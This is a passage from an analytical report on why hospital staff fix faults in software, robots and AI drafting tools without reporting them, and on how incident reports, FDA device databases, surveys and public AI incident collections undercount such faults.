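HCA's second point does not address the issue the nurses raised. *HCA Healthcare's strategic approach to scaling artificial intelligence* reports that the company's scheduling tool cut the work to two or three hours per scheduling cycle. This counts only the time of the managers who make the schedules. The figure would not change if a nurse spent her break looking for a colleague to swap with, or if a charge nurse rang round for someone to cover intensive care. The software may have moved some of the work to people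 whose hours nobody was measuring, although neither side has published figures that would show this.

It is also hard to know how much of the trouble Timpani caused. Wells and Park dispute that there is a shortage of nurses and argue that hospitals employ too few to cut costs. If they are right, no software could have filled every shift without disappointing someone, and a manager with a spreadsheet might also have left intensive care short. The nurses would then be compensating for a tight staffing budget as much as for a faulty tool. HCA could test this by comparing units with similar staffing before and after Timpani arrived, and counting how often someone had to change a published schedule.

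## Studies of why staff fix faults without reporting them

A nurse who frees a stuck robot or corrects a drafted note could also report the problem to someone who can fix its cause, but hospital staff seldom do. Researchers began studying why long before software wrote clinical notes, starting with simpler faults such as missing medicines and broken pumps.

### Quick fixes in nine hospitals

Tucker and Edmondson observed 26 nurses at nine hospitals for a total of 239 hours, then interviewed 12 nurses. They recorded 194 failures, of which 166 were problems that held up a nurse's work and 28 were errors. For 93% of the problems, the nurse found what she needed and carried on caring for the patient without telling anyone or looking for the cause.

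That leaves about a dozen problems that led to second-order problem solving. The researchers counted anything that drew attention to a problem, including a telephone call. They did not require an incident report, so the share of problems that reached a hospital's reporting system was probably even smaller.

Nurses who needed help tended to ask people they were close to, even when someone else was better placed to correct the problem. This protected the nurses' reputations for coping and let them avoid talking to bad-tempered doctors, but the people they told could seldom do anything about the cause of the problem.

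Tucker and Edmondson give three organisational reasons for the pattern, all of which hospitals usually regard as strengths. Lack of effort does not explain it, since nine of the ten nurses whom the researchers followed for a whole shift stayed on afterwards to finish their work, for an average of 45 unpaid minutes. The problems were not technically difficult either; in one typical example, a kitchen sent ordinary meals to diabetic patients.

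One reason staff fix faults without reporting them is individual vigilance. Hospitals encourage nurses to take personal responsibility for problems, so a nurse who solves one alone has done what her profession expects, even if she solved it by taking all the linen from the next ward's cupboard. Another reason is efficiency. Hospitals cannot afford spare nurses, and a nurse who is barely keeping up has no time to look for causes.

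The last reason is empowerment, which in practice often meant that managers withdrew from the ward's daily work. This mattered because 91% of the problems came from a breakdown in getting information or materials to the nurse, often from another department. A manager has more standing and more time to take up such problems with the pharmacy or the laundry than a nurse with five patients does.

Quick fixes also make further quick fixes more likely, because they use up time a nurse might have spent on the cause, and so the problem returns. Over the years, the effort wears her out. Still, seven of nine nurses said they felt gratified when they found a way round an obstacle. The nurse who took linen from another unit said she would bring back several sets for her colleagues.

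The researchers mostly chose hospitals with a reputation for excellent nursing, so poor nursing is unlikely to explain why nurses didn't report problems. The sample is narrower than it sounds for a study of nine hospitals, because the researchers spent just over half of their hours in two intensive care units and only 90 minutes at one hospital. They counted what nurses did to get the 93% figure, but the three reasons are their interpretation of what they saw and heard. For example, they noticed that managers who were around heard about more problems, but they did not compare similar wards with and without a manager present.

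### Eight failures in a shift

For *Operational Failures and Interruptions in Hospital Nursing* (Tucker and Spear, 2006), Tucker followed 11 nurses at six American hospitals for complete shifts and recorded minute by minute where they were and what they were doing. The nurses met an average of 8.4 failures per eight-hour shift, most often with medicines or doctors' orders. Tasks lasted 3.1 minutes on average. Nurses switched between patients about every 11 minutes and were interrupted mid-task eight times a shift.

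Only four of the 89 interruptions came from a failure. Most of the others came from patient care, such as relatives asking how someone was. Failures more often stopped nurses from finishing a task. Of the 52 times that nurses had to split a task and return to it later, 18 happened because they were waiting for something that should have been there.

Nurses have to fit reporting in around all of this, and a nurse can easily forget a report she meant to make. An intensive care nurse told the researchers that she would stop preparing an intravenous medicine to take a phone call, then help a colleague, and forget the medicine until she walked back into the room and saw the bag hanging there. If she had freed a robot an hour earlier, nothing in the room would remind her to report it.

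Tucker and Spear also asked nurses and managers in 48 nursing units about the five most common kinds of failure. Nurses recalled 4.5 failures from their last shift, while managers estimated that their nurses encountered 5.7, closer to the 6.4 the observer had counted. The comparison is rough because the response rate was only 26%, but it suggests that ward managers can have a fair idea of how often things go wrong even though few nurses tell them about particular failures. Managers would still need to know about those failures to fix them, and a vendor or regulator probably doesn't have even a rough idea of how often they happen.

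The two papers are not independent evidence. Both include nine hours and eleven minutes of observation on the cancer ward of a children's hospital, so they seem to share at least some shifts.

#### From missing supplies to AI

These findings apply fairly well to machines that visibly stop or fail to deliver. One nurse in Tucker and Spear's study needed two urgent heart medicines that the pharmacy had to load or clear in an automated dispensing system. She made four calls to get the first and three to get the second, and estimated that this took 15 to 20 minutes. To her, a cabinet without the right drug posed much the same problem as an empty linen shelf. Porters who move a bed out of a robot's way are in a similar position, because they have a job to finish and can fix the problem themselves.

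These findings carry over less well to clinical decision tools. The people who can correct a faulty model may work for a company in another city, where a nurse cannot mention the problem to them in person. This should make second-order problem solving rarer. But staff may find it easier to complain about a machine than about a colleague. The nurse who rang intensive care about a missing bed began by apologising, which would be unnecessary with a robot. That advantage disappears if managers blame the user, as senior staff did when a British pharmacy's robot began to deliver the wrong medicines.

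The largest difference is in what staff notice. The 93% figure describes what staff do about problems they know about, but a doctor may never notice a mistake in a draft.

### An experiment with missing supplies

Staff may keep quiet partly because a fix is close at hand. In *The Impact of Workaround Difficulty on Frontline Employees' Response to Operational Failures* (2015), Anita Tucker tested whether they speak up more when the fix is further away. She gave hospital nurses a medication task in a laboratory without telling them that two of the supplies they needed were missing.

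A satellite pharmacy, a small branch pharmacy close to where nurses work, had both items. Tucker randomly placed half the nurses near it and the other half far away. Instead of making the trip, any nurse could use other supplies within reach that would do the job but were risky and against policy. The researchers watched how each nurse responded to the two failures and noted whether she suggested an improvement.

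Nurses far from the pharmacy were more likely to suggest an improvement but less likely to use a workaround that complied with policy. The inconvenience of the distance prompted them to speak up, but it also made them more tempted to use supplies that policy prohibited.

A second experiment again varied nurses' distance from the pharmacy, and also varied how easily they could reach the process owner, the person responsible for the process that had failed. Among nurses far from the pharmacy, those who could easily reach the process owner were more likely to follow policy. Tucker concluded that hospitals could hear about more failures by making them hard to work around, provided that staff could easily reach someone responsible. Otherwise, she expected nurses to resort to forbidden workarounds.

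Another paper by Tucker, *Work Design Drivers of Organizational Learning about Operational Failures* (2014), describes experiments with three changes inspired by the Andon cord, which factory workers pull to call for help when something goes wrong on a production line. The changes were blocking workarounds, providing a support person and teaching nurses to see failures as waste. In *Fostering Organizational Learning* (Tucker, 2012), two of three changes to the design of nurses' work led to more effort to improve things. Together, the experiments are evidence that nurses' silence depends on more than their character, since fairly small changes in their surroundings altered it.

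Random assignment allows a firmer conclusion about cause than any of the fieldwork. But the nurses in the laboratory had no patients waiting, and knowing they were in a study may have made them readier to offer ideas and less willing to break rules. They also dealt with missing supplies in only one session. On a ward, the same item might be missing every week, and a nurse who had twice suggested a remedy without result might not suggest one again.

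An editable AI draft puts every doctor in the easy condition, because a doctor can fix a wrong sentence with a few keystrokes. Software companies have good reasons to make corrections quick, but the quicker they are, the less often doctors may complain. Making drafts hard to edit would be a reckless solution, because a hurried doctor might sign a draft without correcting it. Tucker's nurses were less likely to follow policy when doing so took more effort.

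### Faults that staff do not notice

Staff cannot report faults they do not notice, and physicians seem to miss many of the mistakes in AI-written text. Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting* (2026) quotes Raj Ratwani, who directs a human factors research centre at MedStar Health, an American hospital group. He described simulations in which physicians used AI-generated drafts to answer patients' messages. When a draft contained an error, 75% of the physicians missed it. Ratwani did not blame the physicians. He said that people are generally poor at this kind of watchfulness, so hospitals should not assume that a human reader makes a tool safe.

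A single percentage doesn't show which kinds of mistakes doctors missed. They might miss a slightly wrong date far more often than a dangerous dose. Doctors in a simulation may also miss mistakes they would notice if they knew the patient, though they may read more carefully than they would at the end of a long clinic. The figure is strong evidence that reading a draft is an unreliable way to catch mistakes, but weaker evidence of how many mistakes reach patients in any particular hospital.

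Radiologists have shown a similar weakness. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

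| Radiologists' experience | Mammograms rated correctly, suggestion right | Mammograms rated correctly, suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced readers got fewer than half of the mammograms right when the suggestion was wrong, though they did much better than less experienced readers. The drop in accuracy seems too large for difficult images alone to explain, and it suggests that many readers were following the software rather than checking it. Because the product was imaginary, the experiment measured how radiologists respond to advice they believe comes from AI. Radiologists who used a real product at work might learn to distrust it if it was wrong this often.

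Few errors reach anyone who can fix them when staff miss most errors and seldom report the ones they notice. Suppose that a quarter of doctors notice an error in a draft, as in Ratwani's simulations, and that 7% of those who notice tell someone who could act on it, as with Tucker and Edmondson's nurses. Fewer than two errors in a hundred would then reach anyone able to correct the software. The two figures come from different professions, tasks and decades, so this is not an estimate for any real hospital. But a campaign to encourage reporting could have little effect on its own, because at these rates three quarters of the errors would go unreported even if every doctor who noticed one reported it.

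#### Not knowing that AI was involved

Staff may also notice that something is wrong without connecting it to AI. Ratwani told the same meeting that front-line users may attribute a problem to "something completely different". Nicoleta Economou, who leads the evaluation and governance of AI at Duke Health, added that patients and staff may not know when AI is influencing care. A nurse who reads an incorrect AI-generated summary in a patient's record, for example, may assume that a tired colleague wrote it. If she then corrects the summary or speaks to the colleague, the software's owner does not find out about the error.

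Both speakers run programmes to deal with this problem, and they offered the claim as professional judgement rather than measurement. It is plausible because hospitals now have so many such tools. Duke manages more than 100 algorithms, including some that summarise notes or help write to patients, and few nurses could name them all.

### The reasons staff give

The reasons staff give researchers for not reporting depend a good deal on what the researchers ask about. In *Fix and forget or fix and report*, Hewitt and Chreim (2015) interviewed 40 staff in the general medicine department of a teaching hospital in Ontario, Canada, focusing on problems staff could fix themselves. The interviewees mostly thought a problem was no longer worth reporting once they had fixed it.

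A nurse educator gave the example of alcohol swabs that had dried out in their packets. Most nurses would open five or six until they found a wet one. Eventually someone asked why the swabs were all dry. Other staff rang a doctor who had written an order in the wrong patient's chart, or hand-delivered scan requests because the radiology department kept losing them. None of them seemed to be hiding anything. They thought filling in a report form wouldn't help the patient in front of them, whose problem they had already solved.

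Pride is another reason. Staff spoke of "my" patient, and Hewitt and Chreim link the habit of fixing things to a sense of professional responsibility. ECRI's *Reporting and Second-Order Problem Solving*, an article from an American safety organisation, notes that hospitals praise this kind of ingenuity and often treat asking for help as a weakness. Seventy per cent of the nurses Tucker and Edmondson interviewed thought their manager expected them to work through daily disruptions on their own. One said, "My manager is not interested in hearing about things if they are small."

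#### Fear of blame

Fear is more prominent in surveys about near misses. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,200 operating-room nurses at one large hospital in Nanchong, China, for *Perceived reporting-system function, reporting barriers, and formal near-miss reporting*. Of these nurses, 63% said fear of blame kept them from reporting, and 56% feared damaging their working relationships. Only about a third felt comfortable questioning a surgeon. Most of those who had seen a near miss in the previous year had reported none.

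The most common near miss in this survey was a discrepancy in the count of instruments, sponges or needles. A missing sponge usually means that somebody made a mistake, so reporting it implicates a colleague. No one on the ward was to blame for the dry swabs in Hewitt and Chreim's study. This may explain much of the difference between the two studies, though a Chinese operating room may also be more hierarchical than a Canadian medical ward.

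Fear can keep nurses from reporting even when their own health is at risk. *Underreporting of blood and body fluid exposures among nurses* examined why 232 nurses had not reported all their contacts with patients' blood or body fluids. Fear of blame or of seeming careless weighed heavily with 44.8% of them, and 42.2% feared an effect on their appraisal, contract or promotion. Only 22.0% gave similar weight to the idea that the risk was negligible. The study covered injuries and splashes rather than equipment faults.

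Reviews from other settings also find that blame discourages reporting. *Systematic review of patient safety incident reporting practices in maternity care* identifies punitive workplaces as a major deterrent. *Experiences and Perceptions of Registered Nurses Who Work in Acute Care* includes an Iranian study in which nurses felt that reporting an error put their jobs at risk. ECRI's *AI use in diagnostic care, rural care access* lists a culture of blame among the ten leading patient safety concerns for 2026 and ranks diagnostic AI first.

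How much this fear deters staff from reporting faults in machines probably depends on the kind of workaround they used. A porter who freed a robot has nothing to admit. But in other cases, the staff who know most about a fault also risk the most by reporting it. A nurse who reports unreadable wristbands may have to admit that she has been scanning stickers instead, and she may well be reluctant to do so after the prosecution of RaDonda Vaught. A doctor who reports a mistake in an AI draft may have to explain why he signed three earlier drafts with the same mistake.

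#### Time and futility

The other common reason staff give is lack of time, which deterred 57% of the nurses in Nanchong. *How Were Patient Safety Incidents Responded to, Investigated, and Learned From*, a review of the English health service, describes focus groups in which 52 staff at a mental health and community trust named time as the biggest barrier. They were frustrated at having to enter information that the trust's other systems already held. Many also believed that the main purpose of reports was to assign blame.

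In the Nanchong data, whether nurses reported near misses seemed to depend more on the reporting system than on general time pressure. Li and colleagues compared nurses who had reported a near miss with those who had seen one and not reported it. Nurses rated the reporting system on questions such as whether it was easy to use and whether it led to feedback. Each standard-deviation increase in that rating was associated with 2.19 times the odds of having reported. After adjustment, neither general time pressure nor the climate for speaking up made a significant difference. The result for climate suggests that encouraging nurses to speak up may not be enough on its own.

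The survey cannot show whether nurses formed their views of the reporting system before or after they filed reports. Nurses who have filed a report know where the form is and may think better of the system because they have used it. The association held when the researchers left out the question about feedback, which is somewhat reassuring. Their score for barriers to reporting already included a question about time, so part of the effect of time may appear in the model as an effect of that score.

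Even staff with time to report may doubt that it will achieve anything. Only 23% of the Nanchong nurses agreed that they received feedback after reporting, the lowest share for any of the survey's 20 statements. In *Handling Features of Patient Safety Incident Reporting Software*, 52 people who had filed reports described shortcomings in how their organisations handled reports. Nineteen comments were about reports rarely leading to change and 12 were about a lack of feedback, compared with seven about blame or fear of consequences.

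The numbers are small, but people who have never reported a fault expect blame, while those who have reported one complain more often that nothing happened as a result. That complaint has some basis. ECRI describes an earlier analysis in which Tucker and her colleagues found only one instance where anyone changed the system to stop a problem from recurring. A nurse in Tucker and Edmondson's study said that colleagues on her floor used to suggest changes, but "no one seems to listen and now no one bothers trying".

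### Is it sensible not to report small faults?

Staff can reasonably say that they leave many faults unreported because reporting everything would leave no time for patients. A nurse in Hewitt and Chreim's study described picking up the wrong bag of intravenous fluid, realising at once and putting it back. She had heard that this was a near miss and she should report it. "But we would drown in paperwork if we did that, right?" she said.

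Nurses probably don't have time to report every failure. If a nurse meets 8.4 failures a shift and each report takes ten minutes, reporting them all would take 84 minutes. That is more than twice the 33 minutes a shift that Tucker and Edmondson estimated nurses lost to coping with failures. A ward with five nurses on each of three daily shifts would send in about 126 reports a day, and someone would have to read them. AI could make this worse. Ratwani said that his organisation's evaluations of AI scribes found multiple errors in each patient encounter, so a doctor who saw 20 patients in a day could have at least 40 errors to report.

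ECRI nevertheless maintains that "no problem is too small to report". This is unrealistic if it means filling in a form for every problem, but ECRI also has in mind lighter methods, such as mentioning a problem to a manager on the ward. Tucker and Edmondson argue that hospitals would recover the time spent on causes, and estimate that workarounds use up $256,000 worth of nursing time a year in a 200-bed hospital. They may well be right about the hospital as a whole, but the nurse has to make the effort to report today, while the benefit arrives months later and may go to another ward.

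So staff need some kind of filter, but Hewitt and Chreim's interviews suggest that they often don't use a good one. One resident doctor described a patient who had received short-acting insulin instead of the long-acting kind. The team caught the mistake early, checked the patient's blood sugar and found that all was well, so he saw no need for a report. Few safety specialists would call the mistake trivial, because the wrong drug had reached the patient and only quick action and perhaps some luck had prevented harm.

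Staff also tend to leave faults unreported because they are common. When an interviewer asked whether a patient spending two extra days in hospital because of incomplete paperwork was a major event, a physician replied that it "happens all the time". The physician saw the delay as part of the job, but a frequent delay matters more to an overseer than a single one. Staff who judge each event by how unusual it is and how much harm it did will report rare accidents but not recurring faults.

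Unreported fixes are a particular problem with software because, as Economou warned, an AI tool may repeat an error across many patients and clinicians before anyone recognises it. If a drafting tool left out an allergy once a month for each of 200 doctors, the hospital would have 200 omissions a month, but each doctor would add the missing line and reasonably regard the omission as an occasional slip. None of them would see enough of the pattern to know that it was worth reporting.

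Hewitt and Chreim recommend clearer guidance on what staff should report and why. Such guidance could safely let nurses skip reporting that they picked up the wrong bag of fluid and put it straight back, but staff would have to report a mistake in an AI draft even if correcting it took five seconds and the patient was never in danger, at least until someone had established how often the same mistake was happening.

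## What incident reports, device databases and surveys record

Hospitals fail to record much of the harm their patients suffer, so they probably record few of the faults that staff fix before anyone is hurt. The most detailed American figures come from HHS OIG, the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services. Its reviewers read the records of 770 patients on Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people, who left hospital in October 2018. They found 299 events in which care had harmed a patient, and asked the hospitals whether their own systems had picked up each one.

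HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* reports that hospitals missed 49% of patient harm events. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* adds that the inspector general could not tell whether hospitals had captured another 16%. Hospitals had definitely captured only 94 of the 266 events they responded about, or 35%.

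This still looks much better than the 14% in HHS OIG's 2012 report, *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm*, but that figure covered only incident reporting systems, while the new one also covers other kinds of surveillance. Reviews of medical records flagged 54% of the captured events, and real-time monitoring of patients flagged 40%. Some of the improvement may therefore come from hospitals looking harder for harm rather than from staff reporting more of it. Looking for harm won't reveal problems that workers fix before anyone is hurt, such as when a porter frees a stuck robot.

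*Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events*, from Becker's Hospital Review, reports that staff did not regard 46% of the missed events as harm because they saw them as known complications or side effects. Staff found another 20% hard to tell apart from the patient's disease. Several hospitals required a report only if an event led to serious injury or death. Staff conceded that they should have recorded just 8% of the missed events, so carelessness explains little of the gap, and the reporting systems were mostly working by the hospitals' own rules. HHS OIG has asked two federal agencies to agree on common definitions of harm. Both accepted the recommendation but have yet to carry it out.

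Recording an event did not often lead to a remedy either. Of the 48 captured events about which the inspector general had enough information, hospitals had investigated 17, and 11 of those investigations led to changes such as staff training. One reason hospitals gave for not investigating was that they had found the cause at once and dealt with it. Hewitt and Chreim's interviewees in Ontario gave a similar reason for not reporting problems they had fixed, but here the reasoning came from whole hospitals and concerned patients who had already been harmed.

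Hospitals report even fewer events to outside bodies. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025), a memo to the agency that runs Medicare, found that federal or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of the 94 captured events. Hospitals reported five of those 15 and voluntarily reported another seven. In total, they reported 12 of the 266 events to an outside body, not counting confidential reports to patient safety organisations. Two of the events that hospitals failed to report had contributed to patients' deaths, including one in which a patient with dying bowel tissue had waited five days for surgery.

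### Chart reviews and direct observation

Voluntary reports alone capture much less than 35%. Researchers usually test them against a review of patients' charts, often using a method called the Global Trigger Tool. Reviewers look for clues that something went wrong, such as a blood transfusion or an abnormal laboratory result, then decide whether the patient suffered an adverse event. *Characterisations of adverse events detected in a university hospital* (Rutberg, Borgstedt Risberg and colleagues, 2014) applied this method to 20 randomly chosen records a month for four years at one Swedish hospital. *Estonian adverse events study for multimorbid patients using Estonian Trigger Tool* cites a 2016 review by Hibbert and colleagues, which concluded that voluntary reporting captures about 4% of the adverse events found by this kind of chart review.

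Chart reviewers can also be wrong, but they agree with one another 83% to 94% of the time, according to a review that the Estonian paper cites, so their disagreements cannot account for a gap of this size. *AI-Driven Approaches for Adverse Event Detection* (De Micco, Di Palma and colleagues, 2026) also puts the recorded share of adverse events below 10%. It describes software that searched nearly 300,000 clinical notes and found 34 serious incidents that nobody had reported to the hospital's management. Those incidents could be found because they appeared in the notes, but a doctor who deletes a wrong sentence from a draft before signing it doesn't normally record the deletion.

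Observers can catch errors that staff never record in the chart. *What are incident reports telling us?*, a study of two Australian hospitals by Westbrook and colleagues, found clinical errors, such as wrong doses, in 27.4% of drug administrations and potentially harmful ones in 10.2%, according to Macquarie University's summary. The hospitals' incident systems contained none of them. Many of the nurses presumably didn't know they had made a mistake, so encouraging them to report more would have had a limited effect.

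All of these comparisons start from harm or an error in care. A fault that staff compensate for may involve neither, so no chart reviewer will find it and no one can work out what share of such faults hospitals record. That share is probably lower than the share of harm they record, because a patient's injury is the most obvious reason to file an incident report.

### Reports of events without harm

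Pennsylvania is a more promising place to look for faults that workers compensated for because, unlike most American states, it requires hospitals to report events that did no harm. *Patient Safety in Acute and Ambulatory Care in 2025* (Kepner and Jones, 2026) counted 326,672 reports for the year. Only 4% were of serious events, which are deaths and unexpected injuries that need further care.

Reports of minor events can reveal patterns that reports of injuries cannot. In Betsy Lehman Center's *Rebecca Jones on recent trends in patient safety data*, Jones, who directs research at the state's Patient Safety Authority, says the Authority found that falls around the time of discharge were more than two and a half times as likely to cause serious injury as other falls. The Authority could calculate this only because it also had reports of falls that did little damage.

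Even so, most of the problems staff fix cannot be in this database. Pennsylvania's hospitals filed 32 reports per 1,000 patient days, or about one a day for a full 30-bed ward. At the rate Tucker and Spear observed, a ward with five nurses on each of three shifts would meet about 126 operational failures a day. The two figures do not measure the same thing, because many of those failures were problems like missing supplies, which a state safety agency may not want reported. But the second figure is more than a hundred times the first.

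Jones says that few reports so far have involved AI. Those that do more often credit it with catching a problem, such as a fracture that a radiologist had missed, than with causing one. This is some evidence that AI does more good than harm, but a report is more likely when software catches a radiologist's mistake than when a radiologist catches the software's. If software finds a fracture that a radiologist missed, the patient has a broken bone and somebody has to correct the first reading, whereas a patient whose scan the software wrongly marked simply gets a normal result once the radiologist dismisses the mark.

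Jones asks whether it should count as an event when a clinician disregards a tool's recommendation because it is clinically inappropriate, and suggests that many clinicians may see this as an expected part of working with AI. Workarounds are also hard to find in existing reports. A keyword search will miss some because her team cannot predict every way staff might describe them. She thinks large language models could do better.

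### AI devices in the FDA's database

Manufacturers, hospitals and others send reports of device problems to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which keeps them in a public database called MAUDE. In *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports*, Handley, Krevat and colleagues (2024) examined 429 reports about devices that use AI. They judged that 25.2% were possibly related to the AI, while 34.5% lacked enough information to tell.

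The second figure is more worrying for an overseer. If AI played a part in every unclear case, the share of possibly AI-related reports would rise from a quarter to about 60%. Reading the reports more carefully would not narrow that range, because they lack the information the researchers needed. A nurse who reports that a monitor gave the wrong reading has no way of knowing whether the mistake came from a loose sensor or from the software that interprets its signal.

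A larger study found the same weakness a year later. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examined 943 reports from 2010 to 2023, linked to a set of 823 AI devices. None of the reports recorded where the event happened, which matters for AI because a model that works well in one hospital may do badly with another hospital's patients. In addition, 73% did not record whether the reporter was a health professional, compared with 43% of reports on medical devices generally.

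#### Which devices attract reports

Two products account for 594 of the 943 reports. One is a laboratory system that identifies microbes, and the other is a blood glucose meter with a phone app, sold directly to patients. According to the paper's text, more than 98% of reports came from fewer than five devices, but this is hard to reconcile with its breakdown by product category, in which the four largest categories contain 82%. By either figure, most of the AI devices in the study had hardly any reports.

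Babic and colleagues do not conclude that the two products are bad. The manufacturers may be more diligent about reporting, and no one can calculate a rate without knowing how often people use each device. It may also matter that users can check the results these products give. A laboratory can retest a sample, and a patient who doubts a glucose reading can prick a finger again, perhaps with another meter. A patient at home who gets a strange reading also has no colleague to sort it out, so the obvious thing to do is contact the manufacturer.

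A device with few incident reports can still be risky. Babic and colleagues point to a remote patient monitoring system that had only two reports, both about emergency alerts that failed to reach the people meant to receive them. Nobody was seriously harmed, but a hospital comparing devices by number of reports would have ranked this one among the safest.

The paper also gives a hypothetical example in which doctors in a triage area ignore a decision tool because it does not help them. They are unlikely to report this to the manufacturer as a malfunction, and without a report the manufacturer would have nothing to pass on to the FDA. The abandoned tool would then look the same in the database as one that worked perfectly.

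Some faults cannot appear in a report about a single patient. Suppose a tool gives a patient an 80% chance of having a disease and the patient turns out not to have it. This is not evidence of a fault, since one in five such patients should be healthy. But if the tool gives 80% to each of 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, it is badly wrong. The doctor of each of the 70 healthy patients might reasonably assume that their patient was the one in five. Someone can find the fault only by looking at all the cases together, which a system built on individual reports does not do.

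#### Recalls without warning

In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) searched MAUDE and the safety notices that manufacturers publish through regulators in 18 European countries. Of 903 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024, 826 appeared in neither.

Manufacturers recalled 22 of those 826 devices, so about half of the 43 recalls in the whole group involved devices with no earlier record in either source. The researchers matched records by device and manufacturer name and may have missed some. Still, a regulator who waited for reports before investigating a device would have been too late for many of these. Manufacturers recalled 8 of the 16 devices that appeared in both sources, a much higher rate, but the link is partly circular because safety notices often announce a corrective action such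 as a recall.

Ren and colleagues found that the most common problem among the 43 recalled devices was "usage", which applied to 12 of them and meant that people had not used the device as its manufacturer expected. This includes a nurse who works around a badly designed device, even though the label suggests a careless user. The code does not show whether she departed from the instructions out of haste or because following them did not work.

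*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, which covers devices cleared up to July 2023, found reports of adverse events for 5.2% of the devices and recalls of 5.8%. Both rates were lower than for devices without AI that took the same route to market. AI devices may well cause fewer injuries, since most of them analyse images and few enter the body. But the rates would also be low if clinicians corrected the software's mistakes or blamed them on something else.

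### Faults recorded under the wrong cause

A report can reach the right database and still give the wrong cause, because the person who writes it has to decide what went wrong. Staff may blame a person for a machine's fault, as the British pharmacists did when their robot delivered the wrong medicines. Many reports in the FDA's records instead blame a device for a person's mistake. Babic and colleagues describe a patient whose heart analysis came back negative. The patient later had serious chest pain, and a scan showed that the result had been wrong. The manufacturer reported an injury, but its own investigation found that an analyst had made the mistake and that the software had worked properly.

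Other entries have even less to do with the device. Both deaths among the 943 reports involved users of the glucose meter, but neither family's account connected the death to the meter. In another report, a man got a false reading because he had used expired test strips. Such entries add noise without offsetting the device faults that staff wrongly blame on people, and an analyst who wants to know how often AI fails has to read every account to remove them.

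Hospitals have begun to ask staff whether AI was involved in a safety event, and MedStar Health lets them indicate this in its reporting system. At the event that Healthcare Innovation reported on, MedStar's Raj Ratwani, a researcher on the 429-report study, called this "a weak solution" that won't catch much. A checkbox helps only when the person filling in the form already suspects the software. Nicoleta Economou of Duke Health said at the same event that many hospitals have no consistent way to link a safety event to a particular AI system.

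A better form could at least reduce the share of reports that could not be classified, which was 34.5%. If the software recorded which AI tools had accessed a patient's record that day, staff would not need to guess. An investigator would still have to work out whether one of those tools had caused the problem, which may be difficult if the hospital has not kept the original output.

### ECRI's survey of safety leaders

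A survey can reach people who have noticed an AI error but never filed a report. In August 2026, the safety organisation ECRI opened its problem reporting network to AI errors and published a survey of 124 people, most of them leaders in quality, safety, risk or compliance. Of these, 31% said they had encountered an AI output in the past year that they believed was incorrect or misleading, 34% said they had not and 35% were unsure. Nine per cent, or about 11 people, said an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care.

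"Unsure" was the most common answer, which is striking because most of these respondents hold jobs in which they are supposed to know about errors. Excluding the unsure respondents, as is often reasonable in an opinion poll, would raise the share who reported a wrong output from 31% to 48%. It would also discard the most useful result, that a third of respondents could not say whether the AI around them had made a mistake. If all of those respondents had encountered a wrong output, the true share would be 66%.

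The 34% who answered "no" may not be right either. The AI tools respondents encountered most often were ambient scribes, at 37%, and Ratwani's evaluations of such scribes found several errors in every patient encounter. A hospital where doctors use a scribe like that all day will have many errors in its drafts, even if the head of safety has never seen one. The survey can't show whether those who answered "no" work in hospitals with unusually good AI or in hospitals where doctors fix the drafts without telling anyone.

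These percentages do not describe American hospitals as a whole. ECRI's announcement omits the response rate and how the 124 people were found. Those who answer a safety organisation's questions about AI may be more worried about it than their colleagues, or may have an incident to report. If several respondents worked at the same hospital, one well-known error could account for several answers. Even a random sample of 124 would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points either side of the 31%. Few of the respondents seem to have been ward staff, who see the most faults. ECRI also had a reason to stress uncertainty, since it was asking hospitals for more reports.

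The 31% is also a share of respondents, not an error rate, so someone who met one wrong output counts the same as someone who met 500. The survey is better evidence of what safety leaders can see than of how well the tools work.

### Public collections of AI incidents

Several organisations collect reports of AI incidents in every field, mostly from the news. Denecke, Rivera-Romero and colleagues (2026) searched public collections and found 295 separate health-related incidents from 2012 to 2025, mainly in the United States and Britain. That is fewer than the number of safety reports Pennsylvania's hospitals and clinics file in a single day. The incidents included bias, privacy violations and misinformation.

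Denecke and colleagues warn of under-reporting, and the number of incidents is a poor guide to any trend. An earlier study, *The Unintended Harm of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Denecke, Lopez-Campos and May, 2025), identified 82 health-related incidents. The later total is more than three times as large, but comparing the two does not show whether AI in hospitals is getting more dangerous, because the earlier study used only one collection.

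The AI Incident Database, one of the best-known collections, has the same limits on a larger scale. It added 148 incidents from all fields between May and July 2026, according to Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026). *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), which analyzes 962 of the database's incidents, accepts the criticism that a collection based on media reports is of limited use for learning how systems fail in practice. It argues that the entries are more useful for studying how companies, victims and lawmakers respond after a failure. The AI Incident Database (2026) describes its work as "always a fraction of the unreported (or underreported) reality".

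Faults that hospital workers compensate for are very unlikely to reach the press. Journalists need a victim, a lawsuit or at least a good story, and a porter who moves a bed to compensate for a fault provides none of these. The press did cover Moxi, the robot that American nurses abandoned, because a union and several nurses were willing to talk about it.

Counting news stories can mislead even where accidents are public and dramatic. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the AI Incident Database on self-driving cars, because California requires companies to report their vehicles' incidents to the state. They divided the history of a type of incident into phases, as epidemiologists do with an outbreak, and compared the phases they inferred from the database with those in the state's records. Agreement (Cohen's kappa) was 0.062,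 where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. They conclude that the number of incidents reflects the true rate of harm mixed with how widely people use a technology, how late reports arrive and how much the media cover it. No comparable official record exists for hospital AI, so nobody can run the same test there.

### How staff effort changes the number of reports

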